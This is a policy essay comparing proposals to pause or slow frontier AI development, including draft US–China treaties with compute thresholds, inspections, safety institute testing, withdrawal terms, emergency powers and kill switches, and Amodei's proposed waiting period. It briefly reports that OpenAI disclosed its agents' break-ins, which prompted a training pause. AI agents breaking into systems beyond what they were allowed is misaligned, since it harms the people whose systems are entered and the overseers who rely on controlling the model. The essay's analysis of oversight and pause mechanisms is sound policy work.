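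States may distrust a text that others wrote. Research groups in Europe and the United States wrote the best-known AI drafts, and a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that these drafts serve Western interests. The guidelines behind the 1986 conventions avoided this problem because Soviet and American experts had both worked on them. Scientists from China and the United States have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the two governments now have their own dialogue. Participants in either dialogue could write a first draft together, although officials would still have to accept it.

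### Who would order a pause, and on what evidence

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets out how emergency decisions would be made. An Executive Council of China and the United States would set policy, and a technical body under a director-general would run the agreement from day to day. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a new model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
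|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Developers need no approval |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Governments report the run beforehand, and inspectors from both countries must approve it |
| Above 10^24 | Members ban the run, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology |

The drafters estimate that 16 leading AI chips, the most an owner could keep outside a monitored site, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate the chips would need almost two years to reach 10^24, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

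Before a run in the middle band, the technical body receives the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the developer uses only methods from an approved list, and either country's inspectors can refuse. During training, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, saved copies of the unfinished model. If it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause of that run, or of every run of the same kind, until it judges that training can safely continue.

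If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can also immediately tighten the rules for everyone by lowering the limits on computation, reducing the number of chips an owner may keep unmonitored or restricting more research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless both China and the United States approve them. The first response therefore requires no negotiation, and the two governments then have almost twice as long to decide as the Security Council took to adopt Resolution 1373.

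The weak point is that each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, including, on a plain reading, its orders to pause. Both countries would have to consent before a run could start, but either could then veto an order to pause its own run, even if the run looked suspicious.

By contrast, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would settle disagreements over changing the limits by majority vote. Its council of 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, would vote if it couldn't agree within 24 hours. No country could block a change alone, but China and the United States would have less reason to join a body that could outvote them. The writers acknowledge that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

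Both drafts' limits would apply without requiring a sign of danger first. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that containing a dangerous model that already exists would require more intrusive checks. They accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest building up to the treaty in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building.

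An agreement prepared in advance needs someone to revise it, and this draft's numbers are already going out of date. Its ban started slightly below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. If the computation needed for the same result kept falling threefold a year, a training run at the limit could have matched DeepSeek-V3 by August 2026.

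### A treaty that makes pauses depend on tests

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. It would bind its members from the start, but developers would have to stop only if their models failed to satisfy examiners. China and the United States would both have to join for it to work.

The treaty would require close oversight of models above a computation threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. Other proposals put it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The institutes would test each model above the threshold several times during development, with access to its inner workings. They could also demand a safety case, in which the developer has to show that the risk stays below a stated figure. American nuclear regulators use such a figure for new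 reactors, whose chance of core damage should be below one in 10,000 a year. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to make sure that development paused.

This would almost eliminate the time needed to agree, because governments would have accepted the duty to pause before anyone knew which model would trigger it. The difficulty is that tests give uncertain evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe, but one that passes may be safe too. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping an amateur build a weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would persuade a sceptical minister, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts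 could make a bioweapon with AI's help, but such a trial would take longer.

When the evidence is unclear, a model stays paused if its developers must prove that it is safe, but training continues if the institutes must prove that it is dangerous. The proposed treaty has elements of both rules. The institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, but states have to impose a pause only when the institutes determine that it is not. The recommendations don't settle what happens when the institutes reach neither conclusion, or when one country's institute is satisfied and another's is not, though most real disputes would probably be of these kinds.

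### How an agreement would end

A government may hesitate to limit AI if it can't see how the limits would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a treaty capping the computation used in training last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could leave early in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice.

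The notice period comes from the worry that a country outside the treaty could obtain enough chips to catch up and begin building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members that saw construction start would have about that long to free themselves from the cap.

Finke argues that states are more willing to join an agreement they can leave, since their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Finke does not claim that they would also sign sooner. The 2014 comparison of treaties with and without end dates suggests that they might, though nobody has tested this for AI.

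The objection to an end date is that companies can prepare for it. They could stockpile chips, plan their largest training runs for the day after the treaty expires and lobby against renewal. A cap on computation also gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. At the same rate of threefold a year, a training run at the limit after five years would achieve what takes 243 times as much computation today. Finke accepts that a cap on its own would slow development without stopping it.

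States do withdraw from treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawal that many members still don't recognise. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* makes leaving much harder. It has no end date, requires twelve months' notice and obliges a departing country to give up or disable its large chip clusters. That would protect the remaining members better, but it would also make governments much more reluctant to join. Under Finke's terms, a notice of withdrawal by China or the United States would be a shock, and the others would have four months to replace the agreement, less time than governments needed in 1986.

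### Emergency contacts, incident reports and crisis powers

Trained staff and working contacts help governments find out quickly what happened, which shortens the recognition lag. They also shorten implementation. During the WannaCry attack, specialists in different countries could work together outside normal diplomacy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was central to the national response. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to have a similar role. The institutes already test models under agreements with leading companies, but most only do research or give advice. With a formal crisis mandate, they could send joint teams to investigate an incident, much as WHO brings together doctors from several countries during an outbreak. A shared finding about the cause would make it harder for governments to spend months blaming one another.

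Some of this preparation needs no treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to market failures that AI causes, and the UN's technology office could write a procedure for cross-border incidents.

Wilkinson and colleagues would start the investigation teams among allied countries, where trust already exists. This is the quickest way to begin, but it leaves out China, and the most important recognition lag is between Beijing and Washington. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September could fill this gap if both governments decide who will answer it and what they must report. Institutes can also lose support at home. Leicht recalls that the American government nearly closed its own institute by accident.

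Emergency contacts are useful only if someone has news to pass on. Scholefield and colleagues propose requiring companies to report harm from AI and letting citizens report it too, partly because the public may not support strong measures until it has seen concrete evidence. Companies may fear that a report will help their rivals, so Wilkinson and colleagues suggest anonymous or combined reports as a temporary solution. These would reveal a pattern of failures but be less helpful in an emergency, when officials need to know whose model to stop.

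Governments would also need legal power to act on what they learned. Wilkinson and colleagues propose domestic emergency powers, such as demanding a company's data or restricting a system for a limited time, that start automatically when a defined trigger is met. They also want developers to build in "kill switches" that shut a model down.

Such powers may outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. When the emergency ended two years later, a new law made several of its powers permanent. The duties in Resolution 1373 never had an end date. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that courts should be able to review emergency powers and that governments should use them openly. An automatic end after thirty days, like the one in the MIRI draft, would add some protection, but the French case suggests it would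 not be enough, because legislators can keep renewing a power or write it into ordinary law.

### Calls to slow down

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic called for a worldwide agreement to pause or at least slow the development of frontier models. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training.

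A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) counted over 1,200 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by early August. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking it to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one now. Acting on the request would shorten implementation, which may be the longest of the delays. But the letter sets no deadline, so a government could agree with it and do very little.

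Companies could also slow down together without waiting for governments. In a September letter, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Axios describes the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing while the others wait. A voluntary framework would also not bind a company that refused to join.

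### Amodei's waiting period

In September Amodei argued that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November he proposed principles for a law covering all frontier developers in the United States (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei opposes a general pause, and companies could keep training and selling models under this rule.

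The rule acts directly on the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion, and its delays could add up over successive models. If a company would otherwise go through four generations of models in a twelve-month takeoff, four waits of 60 to 90 days would add eight to twelve months, assuming all progress stopped during each wait. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the older model. Companies could also try to avoid the rule by making each new model only slightly stronger than the last, so the law would need a good definition of "much stronger".

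Anthropic has begun a shorter version on its own. Parekh reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the delay. An actual delay sets a company back, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

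Many people still doubt the company's motives. Its June call for a pause came days after it filed confidentially to go public, and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such warnings as a business strategy. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the November proposals outside Anthropic. The company's commercial interest is a good reason to check how a law would treat its rivals, but it doesn't show that the waiting period would fail.

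The more serious problem is competition from China. Finke estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. If only American companies had to wait, two 90-day waits could use up six months of that lead.

### A month to write the rules

Another proposal would have the United States promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month when an intelligence explosion begins. A panel of experts would decide when it had begun, guided by AI benchmarks, investment and economic growth. During the month, governments would hold a convention to draft treaties on whatever the explosion was about to change. Any country that verifiably paused its own development could send delegates.

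The convention would help most by shortening the recognition lag, because an announcement by an official panel would give politicians a definite moment to act. The pause itself would add a month. The United States would lose little by pausing if its lead was longer than that, although rivals would have an extra month to try to steal its models.

A month is very short for the proposed agenda, which includes limits on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. The experts of 1986 needed about that long for two much narrower treaties. The conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 lasted two months, and the major powers had written much of the text beforehand. The convention could extend the pause only if the United States agreed to keep waiting. A panel might also declare the explosion too early. It might never declare one, and governments waiting for its announcement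 could neglect dangers that built up gradually.

### How the gains compare with past agreements

The table sets each period against the slowest past agreement that governments adopted, or central banks arranged, in that time.

| Source of time | Length | Slowest past agreement that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days per model | None |
| One-month pause | About 30 days | Resolution 1373 (17 days) |
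| Anthropic's training delay | At least 42 days | Resolution 2118 on Syria (37 days) |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days per model | Cheaper swap lines in 2020 (45 days) |
| Finke's notice of withdrawal | About 120 days | The same |
| Finke's five-year term | About 1,826 days | Health Regulations amendments (1,584 days) |

The 1986 conventions would have needed at least five months, and even Finke's five years would have ended 111 days before governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement. The agreements reached within the shorter periods all left the strongest states free to do what they wanted. A single pause of one to three months could therefore give governments time to approve a text they had already negotiated, but probably not to settle what China and the United States would each give up.

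Repeated waits would gain more time. In the example above, they add eight to twelve months, about as long as the Limited Test Ban Treaty took after the Cuban missile crisis. But engineers may need one to two years to prepare monitoring equipment, so they might have to start before the waits begin.

### Whether preparing becomes an excuse

Governments that plan for a crisis may feel free to do nothing until one comes. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best" and would prefer states to agree beforehand. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* advises against measures that only keep open the option of a later halt, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not get much clearer before it is too late.

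Serious preparation costs money now, and anyone can check whether a government is spending it. Drafting a treaty is cheap. If states moving at the 1986 pace would need 18 to 30 months because they lack monitoring equipment, a perfect draft that saved all five months of negotiation would still leave 13 to 25. A government that hires inspectors and pays for the equipment shortens the longest delay, and it can do so without giving up on an earlier agreement. A government that only writes drafts gives weaker evidence that its preparation is serious.

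### Whether the United States needs a treaty

Leicht mainly argues that the United States, which could restrict its own companies through ordinary law, wants very little from other countries on AI. It would rather bargain with other countries over trade or military bases. On this view, drafting agreements in advance won't help, because the country whose consent matters most has no reason to sign.

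This is a fair description of American policy for much of the past two years, but American law cannot restrain Chinese developers. If the US Treasury secretary was sincere when he ruled out a pause because of China, the United States does need something only China can provide. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China also paused, they think the next competitor would need a couple of years to catch up.

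Leicht expects chances for narrow agreements, for instance when an arms race becomes too expensive for the countries leading it, as the naval race had by 1922. American officials would then have a reason to sign, and if a text and trained inspectors were ready, they could do so before the chance passed.
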